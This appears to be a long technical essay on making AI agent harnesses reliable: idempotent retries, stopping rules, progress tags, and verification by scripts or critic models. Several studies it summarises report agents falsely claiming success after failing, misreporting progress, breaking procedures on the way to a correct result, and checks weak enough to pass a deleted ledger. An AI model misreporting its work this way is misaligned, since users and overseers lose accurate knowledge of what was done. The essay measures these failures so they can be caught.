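Suppose an agent has to charge a customer $240 for an invoice. The model calls `create_charge`, and the payment service charges the card, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The call times out, so the harness sends it again. The service treats this as a new request, and the customer pays $480. The second call returns a normal confirmation, so the model reports that the invoice is paid.

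The harness can't tell from a timeout whether the first request failed, succeeded or is still running. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, score an agent's response against each possibility. Applied to this payment, their method gives the following numbers of charges:

| Response to the timeout | First request failed | First request succeeded | First request still running |
|---|---|---|---|
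| Send it again as a new request | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Send it again with its original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Don't send it again | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An idempotency key is a unique string sent with a request so that repeating the request has no further effect. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* explains that if a charge succeeds but the response is lost, a retry with the same key returns the stored result, and the customer pays only once.

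Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises retrying with the same idempotency key and parameters only within the first 24 hours, and then investigating what happened. After 24 hours, Stripe may have deleted the key, and *Idempotent requests* warns that reusing a deleted key creates a new request. Stripe returns an error if the parameters change between attempts, which would also catch a retry in which the model changed the amount.

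The harness has to keep the key the same for every retry. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's ID, the type of action, the arguments and the current time period. If a harness recomputed the key for a retry that fell in the next period, the key would change and the customer could pay twice. Storing the key with the first attempt and reusing it is safer. If the key left out the time period, a second $240 payment that the customer owed would look like a repeat.

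### Why checking first isn't always enough

Without a key, the obvious precaution is to look up the customer's charges before retrying. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) tested this kind of recovery with nine models in September 2026, using simulated services for billing, email, software deployment and similar work. When an action had succeeded and only its confirmation was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked first. When the original request was still running, they repeated the action in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing, and sent a second request before the first took effect.

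Li proves that checking alone can't solve this. If an agent always completes the task within ten minutes when its first request fails, it must send a second request within that time. But the first request might instead be delayed and take effect after an hour. Until then, every check gives the same result as if the request had failed, so the agent sends the second request and the action happens twice. The agent can avoid this only if it knows how long a request can stay pending, or if the service recognizes repeated requests.

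Waiting longer before checking helps, but it costs time. Li compared several methods with four models, using requests that took effect after anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours:

| Method | Action happened exactly once (%) | Average simulated time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| No added safeguard | 34 | 2.8 |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 67 | 6.1 |
| Wait an hour, then check | 84 | 49.9 |
| Every action accepts a key | 92 | 0.9 |
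| The harness also attaches keys | 94 | 1.5 |

Keys also protect against a network that delivers one request twice. The double delivery produces no error, so the model has no reason to check for it. In a broader test, letting every action accept a key cut the rate of duplicates across all faults from 28% to 4%. The models attached keys in 98% of runs. The remaining duplicates occurred when a model sent the first attempt without a key or wrote a new key for the retry.

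A model may not use a valid key even when it has one. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one. The model retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called the invalid one an "alternative key string", but in only 10 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models always used the valid key. A harness can attach the stored key itself so that the model doesn't have to choose, but the service must still support keys, and many don't.

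### Retries and error messages

Automatic retries save tokens because the model never has to process the error. In Li's tests, retrying timeouts and server errors up to three times reduced average use from about 15,500 tokens per run to 10,800. But it also lowered the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. Limiting retries to three doesn't prevent this, because the first retry can already duplicate an action such as a payment. Retrying only errors that indicated the service was busy or had received too many requests did not lower that share, because in those cases the action had not run.

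Clear error messages let the model make the same distinction. Errors that plainly described the problem, such as a renamed field or a temporary outage, led to duplicates in 0.4% of runs. When an action succeeded but returned a general server error, the six strongest models repeated it in 8% of runs. ToolScan's harness answered an invented tool name with the list of available tools, and a wrong argument with the permitted arguments and their descriptions. Such messages use extra tokens and require another run of the model, but they give it the information it needs to correct the call.

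A message can also reassure the model too much. Li told the model that a safeguard would check for an existing action before any retry. When a request was still running, which the check couldn't detect, GPT-6 Sol asked a human operator for help in 3% of runs instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%.

Duplicates are hard to find afterwards. In 90% of the runs that produced one, the agent reported the task as completed.

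### Checks before data changes

Checking every call would be slow, and most calls only read data. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore focuses on mutating steps, which change something outside the model, such as a booking or a refund. These made up 14 to 18% of all steps in the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench.

One study compared each run with a successful reference run and measured the difference in the number of mutating steps. For GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking, each additional step of difference lowered the odds of success by 87 to 96% on airline tasks and by 55 to 92% on retail tasks. A 96% reduction turns odds of 3 to 1 (a 75% chance of success) into 0.12 to 1 (about 11%). A difference of one non-mutating step lowered the odds by only 1 to 19%.

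Part of this contrast comes from how τ-bench scores a run. It examines the final state of the database, so an extra cancellation will almost certainly cause a failure, while an extra search can't change the state at all. The results still show where a check can prevent lasting damage, but they don't show that models reason worse at steps that change the database. A bad search can also cause a bad booking.

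SABER has a second model identify each mutating call, describe it in plain language and ask the user to confirm it. The system also reminds the main model of the relevant rules before such a step, and shortens the conversation history to what matters for the current request. Cuadron and colleagues tested it on τ-bench Verified, their corrected version of the benchmark, with these success rates in percent:

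| Model | Airline, without SABER | Airline, with SABER | Retail, without SABER | Retail, with SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 58.5 | 78.2 | 66.9 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 81.4 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1 | 80.3 | 82.3 | 81.0 |

The weakest model gained the most, while Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse on retail tasks. The airline results cover only 50 tasks, averaged over three runs, so a difference of a few points means little.

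The system asks for about one confirmation every six steps, and it may be possible to avoid many of these. In a separate test with Qwen3 on airline tasks, reminders alone raised success from 58.0% to 68.0%, confirmations alone to 68.7%, and both together to 78.7%. On retail tasks, reminders alone reached 80.8%, compared with 77.7% for the full system. Reminders use tokens but don't interrupt anyone. The confirmations also came from a language model playing the customer, and a person who has already approved five correct bookings may not read the sixth request as carefully.

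A harness also has to distinguish tools that change data from those that don't. Model Context Protocol (2026) lets a tool's provider label it as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat, and treats an unlabelled tool as one that may change or destroy data and isn't safe to repeat. These labels are only hints and may be false, like anything else a provider writes in a tool's definition. Developers would do better to require confirmation for any tool from an unfamiliar server, whatever its label.

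## How does the harness learn that the work is finished?

An agent can make every call correctly and still stop one call too early, so the harness needs some sign that the task is done. In most systems, the model that did the work provides that sign. The harness can instead run its own check, but then someone has to define "done" for each task.

### Who ends the run

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examines how 17 widely used agent frameworks (libraries for building harnesses) decide whether to continue. In 13 of them, the decision depends on something the model writes. Six of these stop when a reply contains no tool call, three when the model calls a special tool for finishing, and two when it writes an agreed marker. The documentation of the other two doesn't specify the signal.

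| Stopping rule | Examples | Whose judgement ends the run | How it can misfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply contains no tool call | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK | The model's, implied by the missing call | The model announces its next step without taking it |
| The model calls a finish tool | smolagents, Google ADK | The model's, stated in a call | The model calls the tool while the goal is unmet |
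| The model writes a marker | CAMEL, AutoGen | The model's, stated in text | The model omits the marker, garbles it or writes it too early |
| A condition in the harness's code is met | LlamaIndex, Dify | The developer's, fixed in advance | The condition is met by bad or missing work |

Only three frameworks leave the decision to the harness's code, and the condition it checks may be unrelated to the task. Semantic Kernel, for example, stops after five iterations by default, whether or not the work is done. The remaining framework, CrewAI, documents an iteration limit but no rule for normal completion. Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks for coverage, so the count doesn't show how common each rule is among agents. But they also read the code of five systems that run inside finished products, including the smart-home software Home Assistant and the coding agent OpenHands, and all five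 use tool calls to decide whether the work is finished.

Under the no-tool-call rule, a harness can't distinguish a final answer from a remark made halfway through. OpenHands records both as "finished", although it has a separate status for an agent that is stuck. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a project for running many agent benchmarks, has a category for runs that end just after the agent announces a concrete next action. It attributes many of these cases to the harness, such as OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 mini, where the end of a turn counted as the end of the task. In Pipecat, a framework for voice agents, a tool can also cause the stop by returning an empty result, because the harness then doesn't run the model again.

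A finish tool lets the harness distinguish a remark from a decision to stop, and gives it a chance to intervene. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) notes that the harness can then check whether background work is still running. The tool also creates new problems. A model may write an introductory sentence next to the finishing call, and a harness that mistakes this sentence for the closing message will stop too early. If the harness asks for the closing message again, the model may reword it, and the user gets two versions of it.

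Some harnesses combine several rules. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) ends a run when the model calls a completion tool, replies without a tool call, fails three times in a row to recover from an error, or reaches an iteration limit. If the model signals completion while items remain on the task list, the harness first prompts it to deal with them. This check misses any work that was never added to the list.

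None of these signals shows that the result is right. Wang and colleagues give an example from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. A GPT model had to fix a slow internet connection without a simulated customer. The speed test showed 27.5 Mbps, but the task required at least 200. The model called the `done` tool anyway, and the harness ended the run. A harness with access to both numbers could have caught the error by comparing them.

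### Progress reports on τ²-bench

An agent that could reliably track its progress could judge well when to stop. Wang and colleagues tested how well agents track their progress by adding one rule to τ²-bench's telecom tasks. The agent had to end every message to the customer with one of four tags, to show that it still needed information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had completed the task. To find the correct tag, they replayed the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the simulated environment and checked its state. The state is the same in the first two stages, so they accepted either tag before the agent's first change.

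Of the eleven models that ran all the tasks, seven attached a tag to at least 93% of the messages that required one. The other four did so in at most 10%, which would make them useless to a harness that waits for tags. Here are the percentages of correct reports for some of the models that usually complied:

| Model | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.5 | 87.3 |
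| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.3 | 67.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 48.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.1 | 63.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.7 | 63.6 |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra do not count a formatting error as a failure. GPT-6 Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, a data format, so the original scoring program counted all of its reports as wrong. A harness that looks for a tag at the end of the message would have missed them too.

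The older models reported accurately before they acted (GPT-5.5 was right 99.4% of the time) and after they had finished. In between, their reports became less accurate as the work went on. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 21.7% in the first fifth of the mid-task stretch to 7.3% in the last fifth. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 got every mid-task report wrong in about two thirds of the runs that had at least two.

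Many of these errors are harmless if the harness uses the tags only to decide when to stop. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82 to 90% of the wrong tags named an earlier stage, which would have kept the run going. The other 10 to 18% marked the task as complete, which would have ended the run too early. GPT-4.1 was wrong so often that these false completions amount to roughly 9 to 17% of its mid-task reports, and a long task gives it many chances to make one.

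GPT-6 Astra made the opposite error. All its wrong reports after completion named an earlier stage, so a harness relying on them would have run for too long. But many of these errors seem to come from a disagreement about what "completed" means. In 18 of the 70 errors, the task ended with a transfer to a human agent, and the customer's problem was still unsolved. In another 42, the customer had not yet said that the problem was gone. A careful human agent might also wait for that. Wang and colleagues identified these confirmations by keywords and don't claim that caution caused the errors.

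An agent can also complete a task while misreporting its progress. In one run, GPT-5.5 completed the task although both of its mid-task reports said it had not yet changed anything.

### Reports in a scripted task

In a natural conversation, researchers can't choose when the agent reports. Wang and colleagues therefore built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted tasks in scheduling and customer support. Each model receives a fixed history and writes only the next reply, so an early mistake can't affect a later test. In one case, nearly the same as the earlier calendar request, the meeting has moved to Friday but the participants haven't been told. The correct reply says that notifying the participants comes next and ends with the tag for unfinished work.

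A model can fail here by leaving out the tag, formatting it badly, choosing the wrong one, or calling `notify_participants` instead of replying. The table shows the percentage of correct replies at four points for four of the seven models in the main test:

| Model | Waiting for information | Ready to act | One step done | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.7 | 58.2 | 34.5 | 54.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.9 | 5.8 | 14.0 | 75.0 |
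| Qwen3.5-122B | 83.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 21.7 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 97.9 |

Every model except GPT-5.5 did significantly better at the end than at the three earlier points combined, by 29 to 89 percentage points. Wrong tags, the main problem on τ²-bench, were uncommon here. In a later run with the same seven models, at the two points where an action was available or pending, 48% of the replies were tool calls, 25% left out the tag, and only 11% were correct.

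The tool calls count as errors because the system prompt required the model to confirm each consequential step with the user. Some users who had asked for both steps would have been happy with the calls. They are errors in following a procedure and don't show that the model had lost track of the task. The tagging rule also caused some of the errors. Without the rule, two of nine models replied in text at only about half of the intermediate points, and adding it lowered those rates by 10 and 16 percentage points. The rule made no clear difference for six of the nine.

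StageIF can't explain why the middle is hard, because the stage of the task, the length of the history and the available actions all change together. Distance from the original instruction can't be the whole reason, though, since most models recover at the last point, which is the furthest from that instruction.

### Attempts to improve the reports

The six models with a clear gap between the end and the earlier points don't seem to have merely lost track of the stage, because stating it correctly in the prompt closed at most about a sixth of the gap. Replacing the four tags with a single constant tag, so that the models had nothing to judge, didn't generally close it either.

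A reminder just before the reply lowered the share of missing tags at the two action points from 25% to 17%, but the share of tool calls stayed at about half. Reasoning before the reply was similarly limited. In the four models where Wang and colleagues could verify that reasoning was on, it changed accuracy at the earlier points by between −12.5 and +7.5 percentage points, compared with gaps of 52 to 88 percentage points. In one of these models, missing tags were rarer and tool calls more common with reasoning on.

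A harness could also ask the model about its progress in a separate request. Models named the correct stage in 98% of 2,654 such requests, but the correct answer was always "needs information", so a model that always gave that answer would have scored 100%. A second test put the same question to models that had already reported an unfinished task as complete, and they repeated the wrong answer in all 820 cases. A follow-up question can therefore recover a missing report, but it is a poor way to check whether a report is correct.

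When Wang and colleagues removed the tool for the unfinished step and added a note that another system would handle it, the share of replies that falsely reported completion rose from 6% to 64% across nine models, a much larger effect than any of these repairs had. In such replies, "completed" may well mean that the model has nothing left to do, while the harness treats it as a sign that the user's task is done. This ambiguity could affect any agent that passes part of its work to another system.

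When models only had to add a marker to their final reply, they did so 99% of the time. They have trouble mainly with repeated reports during the work, so a harness that uses markers would do better to ask for a single one at the end.

### Four designs on the same tasks

Wang and colleagues then let eight models carry out the scripted tasks in a working environment that recorded whether both steps had succeeded. They compared the marker and no-tool-call rules with a harness that read the task's state and told the model to continue if work remained. Each design had 576 runs, with these outcomes in percent:

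| Design | Task completed | Stopped by a missing marker | Stopped by a false "completed" | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker in replies | 40.8 | 22.7 | 1.6 | 33.3 |
| No tool call | 53.8 | 0 | 0 | 45.5 |
| Harness checks the state, plain prompt to continue | 40.8 | 0 | 0 | 59.0 |
| Harness checks the state, prompt that allows default values | 81.1 | 0 | 0 | 18.6 |

The marker design's task completion rate was 13.0 points lower than the no-tool-call design's. False claims of completion explain little of this gap, because they ended only 1.6% of the marker runs. Missing markers ended far more runs, usually while the agent was still clarifying the request. The no-tool-call design can't fail that way, but 45.5% of its runs stalled because the agent wrote a message when it should have acted. Control then returned to a simulated user who had nothing to add. A real user might get the agent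 moving again by writing "go on", but an unattended agent would remain stalled.

The 13-point difference doesn't measure the effect of the stopping rule alone. Only the marker design included instructions for reporting, and these may have affected how the models worked. The marker rule was also unusually strict, because it ended the session at the first missing marker instead of asking for it. The difference also depends heavily on one model, Qwen3.5-35B, which completed 2 of 72 runs with markers and 51 without. Leaving it out reduces the difference to about 5 points. Qwen3.5-122B did 25 points better with markers.

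The two designs with a harness check show how much the wording of the harness's message matters. Both had access to the true state of the task. In the better one, the harness told the model to proceed with the information it had, use defaults for the rest and carry out the remaining steps. This instruction raised the completion rate from 40.8% to 81.1%. The simulated users in the other two designs also allowed defaults, so the fairer comparison is between 81.1% and 53.8%. Even then, the prompt to continue came from the system in one design and the user in the other, which could also have affected the result.

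Wang and colleagues separated the effect of the stopping rule from the model's behavior by taking 336 older recorded runs and working out where each rule would have ended them. A rule based on the model's markers ended 114 runs correctly, and a rule based on the true state ended 164. The recorded behavior was identical, so the difference of 50 runs comes from the rule alone. The other 172 runs were incomplete even under the better rule, and no stopping rule can fix that.

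### What a check costs

A harness can read the true state of a scripted task because the task's developer has defined the finished state. For other tasks, someone has to write that definition. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tested a strict version of this approach. For each task, a contract lists the required answers, the people, things and dates they must cover, and the calculations allowed. To stop, the agent must link every answer to specific tool results. A program then checks that those results exist, came from successful calls and fit the request. It also repeats the calculations. If anything doesn't match, the agent has to continue.

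Liu started agents from unfinished tasks, most of them with a planted fault such as a missing answer or data for the wrong date. With the contract, none of 66 runs stopped without adequate evidence, compared with 40 of 66 under an ordinary controller. The agent also completed slightly more tasks with adequate evidence, 97 of 132 compared with 92. On average, a run with the contract took 0.9 more steps, used about 4,650 more tokens and cost a quarter of a cent more. A language model that read the full record and judged whether to stop did worse than the contract on both kinds of error: it accepted 18 of the 66 unfinished runs and prevented 21 of 66 finished ones from ending.

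Running the program therefore adds little overhead, but writing the contract takes more effort. Liu's tasks were synthetic and took only six forms, such as looking up a value or comparing two periods. A support desk would need a contract for every kind of request and would have to update it when the rules change. The program also relies entirely on the contract, so if the contract doesn't require telling the participants about the new time, the agent can stop without telling them.

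*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) catalogues 69 agent tasks, each with a check that the agent can't edit, and shows that many of these checks are less strict than they look. Much of what seems to need judgement can be computed. For instance, an objective counts as measurable if it has a number, a unit and a deadline. Other substitutes for judgement are cruder, such as treating a text as readable if its sentences average no more than 25 words.

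To test the checks, Bhardwaj and colleagues damaged finished work and recorded whether the checks caught the damage. They found 47 defects in checks that had passed review and gone into use. One check accepted an operating manual with all seven required headings and nothing under them. Another verified only that a ledger balanced, which an empty ledger does, so an agent could have passed by deleting every entry. After repairs, the checks caught all 209 damaged versions, but these contained only faults that the developers had already fixed the checks to catch. When the researchers tried new kinds of damage, the same checks accepted 23.3% of them.

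These checks come from one group, and a check with gaps may still be better than none. According to its documentation, DeepSeek's open-source harness, published in August 2026, relies on "worker self-declaration" to determine completion and leaves an independent evaluator for later. Writing a check is most worthwhile for tasks that recur often or do lasting harm when they go wrong. In programming, it often takes little effort because the project already has tests.

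### A second model as the judge

For one-off tasks, a harness can ask a model to look for faults in the work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of doing this with seven coding models on selected tasks from the benchmarks Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. Without added verification, the models solved about 55% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and about 71% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

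Sending the agent back to check its own work changed success by 0.7 to 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and by −0.5 to 6.2 on SWE-bench Verified, depending on the wording and timing of the instruction. Designs that rejected the agent's first attempt to finish raised the cost to 1.48 to 1.76 times the original. A separate critic model helped more. It could run its own tests on the result but couldn't change it, and it reported any faults to the agent. This raised success by 5.9 to 9.5 points on Terminal-Bench and 3.9 to 6.6 on SWE-bench Verified, at no more than 1.25 times the original cost. The critic was a cheap model, and nobody had to write a check for each task.

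In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a search pattern for dates in log files, tested it and declared the work done. Its tests relied on the same mistaken assumption as the pattern, so they didn't reveal the error. The critic then tried a line in which the date came before the IP address, and the pattern missed the date. The agent fixed the pattern and passed.

It is less clear how much the critic should know about the agent's work. *StateAct* (2026), a system for operating computers, gives its checker only the task and access to the machine, so that the agent's own account can't sway it. If the checker finds a gap, the agent gets up to three rounds to fix it. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests, critics that also received the full record of the run did better on Terminal-Bench, with no consistent difference on SWE-bench Verified. The record takes more compute to process and may repeat the agent's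 mistakes, but it helps the critic work out where to look.

A critic's approval is still weak evidence that the work is finished. Even with four rounds of review, the agents solved only 66% of the Terminal-Bench tasks. Sending an agent back to check its work can also introduce errors. When asked to recheck its work, Kimi K2.7 Code tested a deployment by publishing test content, left the content in place and failed a task it had passed without the recheck.

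As a compromise, coding agents now let the user define the end of the task in a sentence. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes a command that takes a condition, such as "all tests in test/auth pass". After each turn, a small model classifies the condition as met, not yet met or impossible, and the harness starts another turn if work remains. The small model receives only the conversation and can't run commands or open files. If Claude never ran the tests, the small model can detect this only from the missing output. Anthropic therefore advises users to name both the end state and the way to prove it. For goals in Codex, OpenAI similarly recommends giving one objective, one stopping condition and the commands or files that show progress. For a firmer check, Claude Code users can have a script run at the end of every turn.

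A script and a model can also check the work together. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if both must approve the result, the harness can't accept more faulty work than it would with the script alone, however bad the model's judgement is. For example, if the script would pass 20 of 100 faulty results and the model catches half of those, only 10 get through. If the model also rejects 5 of every 100 good results, the agent goes back to work on those 5 and may break them. The guarantee doesn't hold if either approval is enough, because an agent that persuades the model no longer has to satisfy the script.

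## Why do agents stop too early, or not at all?

In most harnesses, a reply without a tool call ends the run, even if the reply is empty. Anthropic documents that Claude sometimes responds to a tool result with only two or three tokens and no content, and that the stop reason is `end_turn`, the same as for a finished answer. If this happened after the call to `move_event`, the user would get a blank reply and the participants would not be notified.

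One common cause of stopping too early is text added after a tool result. Tool results go back to the model in a user message, and some harnesses follow them with a line such as "Here's the result". The history then shows the user writing something after every tool result, and Claude follows the pattern by ending its turn. Sending the result alone fixes this. The other common cause is a harness that sends Claude's completed reply back with nothing added. Claude has already ended its turn, so it ends it again. Resending an empty reply doesn't help for the same reason. As a last resort, Anthropic suggests adding a user message that says "Please continue".

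### False completion

A false claim of success is harder to notice than a blank reply because it looks like a normal ending. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 runs by eight models from the public τ²-bench leaderboard and sorted the 1,730 failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message. In 616 of them (36%), the agent claimed success, with phrases such as "successfully" or "has been cancelled". In 753, it admitted failure, asked a question or passed the customer to a person. The other 361 were unclear. A hand check of 200 labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

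These figures are shares of failures, but a user needs to know how often a claim of success is false. Assuming every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 11% of such claims were false in the airline tasks and 12% in the retail tasks.

Models differed widely in how often they falsely claimed success after failing. GPT-5.2 did so in 13% of its failures, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. In its written reasoning, the Qwen model tended to explain why an action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

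In the telecom tasks, only 3% of failures were false completions. The simulated customer in these tasks can also act and check the result, which may discourage false claims. But this is one domain with 15 cases, and Advani's list of phrases seems better suited to refunds and cancellations than to a repaired phone connection.

A second test, the AppWorld benchmark of tasks in personal apps, avoids the problem of wording because agents record "success" or "fail" in a database. Of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, 76% were marked "success". In the typical run, the agent read data several times, changed nothing and reported success. The models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, date from 2024 or earlier, so the 76% rate is mainly of historical interest.

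Having another model read the record did little to catch false completions. Advani tried five judge models with several prompts, and the best AUROC was 0.64. The judges treated confident wording as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. If people reviewed the 10% of runs that each method ranked most suspicious, they would catch 72% of the false completions with the classifier and 13% with the best judge, though half of the runs the classifier flagged would be fine. The classifier's AUROC fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, so it needs new examples for each kind of work. The judges were older models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they could only read the record. The critic models in Zhang and colleagues' coding tests could run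 their own checks, which is probably a large part of why they were more useful.

### Finishing without reporting it

An agent can also complete a task and fail to stop. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured both this error and stopping too early, using 20 models and 1,000 tasks, such as turning on a lamp, in simulated houses. The agent sees only what a camera would show, is never told directly whether an action worked, and has to end with a report. One score records whether the house reached the right state, and a second also requires a correct report.

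Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of tasks. Doubao also reported it correctly in 37.1% of tasks, but InternVL did so in only 17.4%. In 201 of the 399 tasks where InternVL reached the goal, it never reported. Most of its actions after reaching a goal were further movements around the house.

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4 had the opposite problem: they falsely reported success in 69.9% and 54.0% of tasks, respectively. For the ten models that Chen and colleagues studied most closely, 65 to 88% of the false reports of success came when the agent had made no progress. The experiment can't show whether the model misjudged the scene or reported success just to end the task.

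Feedback that reduces an agent's false reports can also make it more likely to end a task without reporting at all. When Chen and colleagues told the agents whenever an object was too far away or a path was blocked, Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points. But tasks that ended without any report rose by 8.5 points, and correctly reported successes rose by only 0.9 points. The same feedback raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's correctly reported successes by 13 points, mostly because it reached the goal more often and already reported well when it did. Software agents usually get a result after every call, so their error rates may be quite different.

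### Successes that break the rules

Even a true report of success can hide a problem. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a run a "corrupt success" if the final state is right but the agent broke the procedure on the way. They ran three models four times on each τ-bench task. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent had followed the rules, described them correctly, reported data accurately, done what it said it did, respected the user's wishes and answered the user's questions. These are the success rates in percent, before and after removing runs that failed any of the six tests:

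| Model | Retail, all successes | Retail, rules kept | Airline, all successes | Airline, rules kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79 | 58 | 60 | 44 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61 | 27 | 48 | 30 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68 | 16 | 40 | 9 |

Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt airline successes and confirmed 94 to 95% of them. This suggests that most of the violations the judge found were real, but doesn't show how many it missed. One recurring fault in GPT-5's runs was that, after the user confirmed an action, the model said it would carry it out but stopped without making the tool call.

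Any violation disqualifies a run under this test, whether it is a misquoted rule or a forbidden refund, so the results depend heavily on which rules the test includes. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found a violation in 48 of 58 perfect-score τ²-bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The most common violation was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which often doesn't affect the outcome. A harness that checks only the final state will accept both harmless and serious violations.

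### Loops without a firm limit

A harness can keep an agent from stopping even when the developer never wrote anything that looks like an endless loop, because the cycle may pass through a retry rule, a tool and a framework setting in three different files. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a program that searches for such cycles without running the agent. It translates code written for eight agent frameworks into a common form and maps which operation can follow which. It then looks for cycles that can repeatedly call a model or a tool, or keep adding to the history, and checks whether a firm limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output, such as "stop when there are no more tool calls", doesn't count as a firm limit, and neither does a limit on an inner loop that an outer loop can restart forever.

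The program found 340 candidates in 6,549 agent projects. GPT-5.5 narrowed these to 74, and after reading the code, Hou and colleagues confirmed 68 in 47 projects, or 0.7% of those searched. "Confirmed" means that they found no firm limit, not that they watched the agent run forever. The count is probably low, because they found seven more cases by checking alerts from two other methods, and when they repeated the GPT-5.5 step, it kept only 64 and then 60 of the 68.

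The most common faults were retries without a limit (17 cases), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents (14). A project called LiteRAG asks the model for a plan until it gets one it can parse. It hides the parsing errors, so the loop continues as long as the model keeps using the wrong format.

A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA reacts to an empty reply by adding "Respond with a real output" to the history and running the model again. This is much like Anthropic's last resort, but with no limit on the number of attempts. Each attempt also makes the input longer, so the cost grows faster than the number of attempts. If the input starts at b tokens and every round adds k, then n rounds process

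n × b + k × n × (n − 1) / 2

tokens of input. With b = 10,000 and k = 1,000, three rounds process 33,000 tokens and 254 rounds process about 34.7 million.

### Activity without progress

*Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (Armin Catovic, 2026) describes a test at the company Funnel, which randomly assigned tasks on its internal data platform to GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 repeated the same successful database query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another. In one of these runs (Catovic doesn't say which), the model was trying to get more data from a tool that showed only a 20-row preview. Since every call succeeded, checking only for errors would not have caught the repetition.

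Opus handled most of the platform's flaws, so the model mattered as well as the tool. GLM-5.2 took 7.8 seconds per model call, compared with 18.1 for Opus, but it averaged 19 tool calls per task to Opus's 11 and took 14% longer overall. Labeling the tool result "rows 1–20 of 4,310" and including instructions for getting the rest might have prevented the repetition.

An agent that does something new each time but achieves nothing is harder to notice than one that repeats the same call. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent edit a website to increase signups by simulated users, but the agent couldn't observe the signups. Each run had six rounds, with one change per round. In all 54 rounds of the main test, the agent claimed that its change was an improvement, but 56% of the changes didn't raise signups.

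They compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change. The site had about 33 signups at the start, and each row is an average of three runs:

| Who decides | Kept changes that didn't help | Useful changes rejected | Highest signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 56% | 0% | 95 | 77 |
| A stronger model that reads the files and changes | 44% | 37% | 100 | 87 |
| A program that measures signups | 0% | 0% | 113 | 113 |

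The zeros in the last row are guaranteed, because the program kept a change only if signups rose. In one run where the agent decided for itself, three good changes raised signups from 33 to 104. The agent then added a customer quote and other common sales devices, and signups fell to 91, though it had recorded six improvements.

The stronger model's errors depended on what it could observe. In a second task, success meant meeting five requirements visible in the files, such as having an email field. There, the stronger model kept no useless changes, but half of the changes kept on the agent's own verdict were still useless. Outside measurement is therefore most valuable when the work itself doesn't show whether it succeeded.

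This was a small pilot with one agent model, and a fixed formula determined how the simulated users reacted, so the final signup figures are rough. The measurement also rewarded the agent for removing email verification, even though doing so would probably bring a real company some worthless signups.

### Ending a run in time

No single rule covers all these failures. A step limit stops an endless loop but doesn't detect false completion, and a check of the goal does nothing if the agent never claims to be finished. A harness can combine the remedies in this order:

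1. Before the run, set limits on steps, time and money. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 20 to 50 steps as typical. The limits should cover the whole run, because nested loops multiply. Ten attempts of 20 steps each, with up to three tries per step, allow 600 model calls.
2. After each tool result, compare the call and the result with recent ones. For long tasks, also compare the state of the work, such as the number of passing tests. If nothing has changed for several steps, tell the model so. If that doesn't help, stop the run.
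3. When the model signals that it has finished, check the goal with something other than the model's own account. If the check fails, return the reason to the model and let it continue within the same limits.
4. When the run ends, record why under a fixed name, along with what the agent has already changed.

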